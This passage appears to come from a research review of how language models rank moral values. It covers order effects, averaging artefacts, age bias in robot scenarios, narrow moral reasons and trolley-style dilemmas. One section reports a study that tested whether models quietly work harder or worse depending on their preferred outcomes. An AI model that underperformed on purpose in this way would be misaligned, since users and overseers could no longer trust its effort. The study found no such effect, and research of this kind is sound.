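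Wasson and colleagues compared seven values in all 21 possible pairs. They wrote six versions of each pair, from severe wrongs to mild ones, and presented each version in both orders, which gave twelve sets of answers per model. They measured the probability that the model gave to each answer before it wrote anything, rather than sampling many replies. The answers in 36 of the 60 sets contained no cycles, so some ranking of the seven values could account for them. Models followed such a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2.

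Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons, although the order should make no difference. Physical care, the value closest to protecting people from injury, usually ranked near the top, but in one of Grok's sets it fell from first to sixth out of seven when the researchers reversed the order.

Averaging can make a model appear to have a clear ranking when it has none. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to rank physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. An invented example with three wrongs shows how this can happen.

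| Chance of judging the first wrong worse | One order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury against unfairness | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Unfairness against disloyalty | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Injury against disloyalty | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first column, injury is worse than unfairness, unfairness is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty is worse than injury, which is a cycle. The second column contains a different cycle. In the average, injury ranks first, unfairness second and disloyalty third, although no single set of answers fits that order.

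Mazeika and colleagues may have found so few cycles partly because they combined both orders of each comparison before checking for them. Their list also contained many easy comparisons, and models seem to be most consistent where one outcome is plainly better. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that people's moral judgements also shift with the order of questions. They tested the models with reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons before answering might do better.

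Whether a language model favours old people can depend on the setting. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (June 2026) examined models that control robots and have to put one person ahead of another. In Chinese-language scenarios, 14 of 16 sets of answers about care strongly favoured the young, while 13 of 16 about service leaned towards the old. The models disagreed more over age than over any other trade-off. In 41 of 48 sets, Mistral Large favoured the young more for countries where people do so more, but GPT-4o did this in only 13. A company could therefore change how its robots treat old people by switching supplier, or by moving the same robot from a care home to a shop.

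### From a stated choice to an action

A model's ranking of lives might be stable yet have no effect on what the model does. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) notes that people's stated preferences often differ from their behaviour and that language models show a similar gap. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman looked for a link between preferences and behaviour in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

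Researchers first asked the models to choose between numbers of lives saved in different countries, religions and animal species, and between political policies. The rankings were coherent enough to predict about 94% of the choices the researchers had held back. Each model then wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In one version, winning would bring about an outcome the model had ranked highly, and in the other, one it had ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which compared the two texts.

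Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when directly urged to try hard, and that work won 76.8% of comparisons against work from the ordinary prompt. Work done for a harmful prize was worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against work done for no prize. So the promised consequence could affect the writing, but the models' own rankings of lives did not.

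This is reassuring about the danger that a chatbot might quietly work harder for people of one nationality than another, but much less so about triage. Software that chooses between patients puts its ranking into effect just by choosing, so it needs no further motive to act on it. If a hospital connected a model's answer directly to its waiting list, a preference for younger patients would affect care immediately. If the model only wrote summaries for a doctor, the preference might have no effect, or it might influence which facts the summary left out. A forced choice between two invented patients can't predict which would happen, so the hospital would have to test the whole system on realistic cases.

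### The reasons models give

Models also draw on fewer reasons than people do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas from an online advice forum, along with commenters' verdicts and reasons, and had ten models judge the same cases. The models' verdicts matched the commenters' when nearly all commenters agreed, but the match worsened as people disagreed more. In the most evenly divided cases, the GPT models often gave the same verdict every time, and the share of their verdicts calling the behaviour acceptable differed from people's by about 34 percentage points.

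Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for commenters' top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of commenters'. Commenters brought up child welfare only about 7% more often than models did, which is weak evidence that models overlook children.

It is reasonable to compare one model with thousands of commenters if the model would do the work of many people, even though any single commenter also has a limited range of reasons. Patients at a hundred hospitals now meet many doctors with different views, and a consideration that one doctor misses may occur to another. If all the hospitals used the same model, they would all miss whatever the model missed. Russo and colleagues brought the models' judgements much closer to people's by prompting the models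 with values that people tend to raise on each topic, but this increased the variety of values by only 13%.

Asking a model to reason at greater length does not reliably bring its choices closer to people's. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 trolley problems in August 2025 and told them to follow one of ten moral outlooks, such as utilitarianism or fairness. The reasoning models were more decisive and gave more structured explanations, but did not always agree better with the public. In one problem, a trolley was heading for five people and pulling a lever would kill four others instead. On a public website, 68% of voters chose to pull the lever, and so did every model. Takemoto found that reasoning brought models closer to people, but this was mostly true of small models. That comparison used average preferences over thousands of dilemmas, so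 a model could be closer to people on average and still be too certain in a particular case.

People who face two bad options often look for a third, and models can too. For *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (June 2026), Choi, Yang and colleagues added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for instance by involving somebody new. When people had written the added options, human participants chose one of them 60% of the time and the 15 models 41% of the time. When GPT-5 had written them, participants chose one 62% of the time and the models 82%. The two sets of dilemmas were different, so authorship may not explain the whole change in the models' choices. Still, the models' willingness to compromise seems to depend partly on the wording of the compromise.

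A kidney can go to only one patient, so adding options to experiments about who receives it would not help. A car in traffic can usually take a position between two others, as in option B, but experiments that offer only A and C can't show whether a model would choose B.
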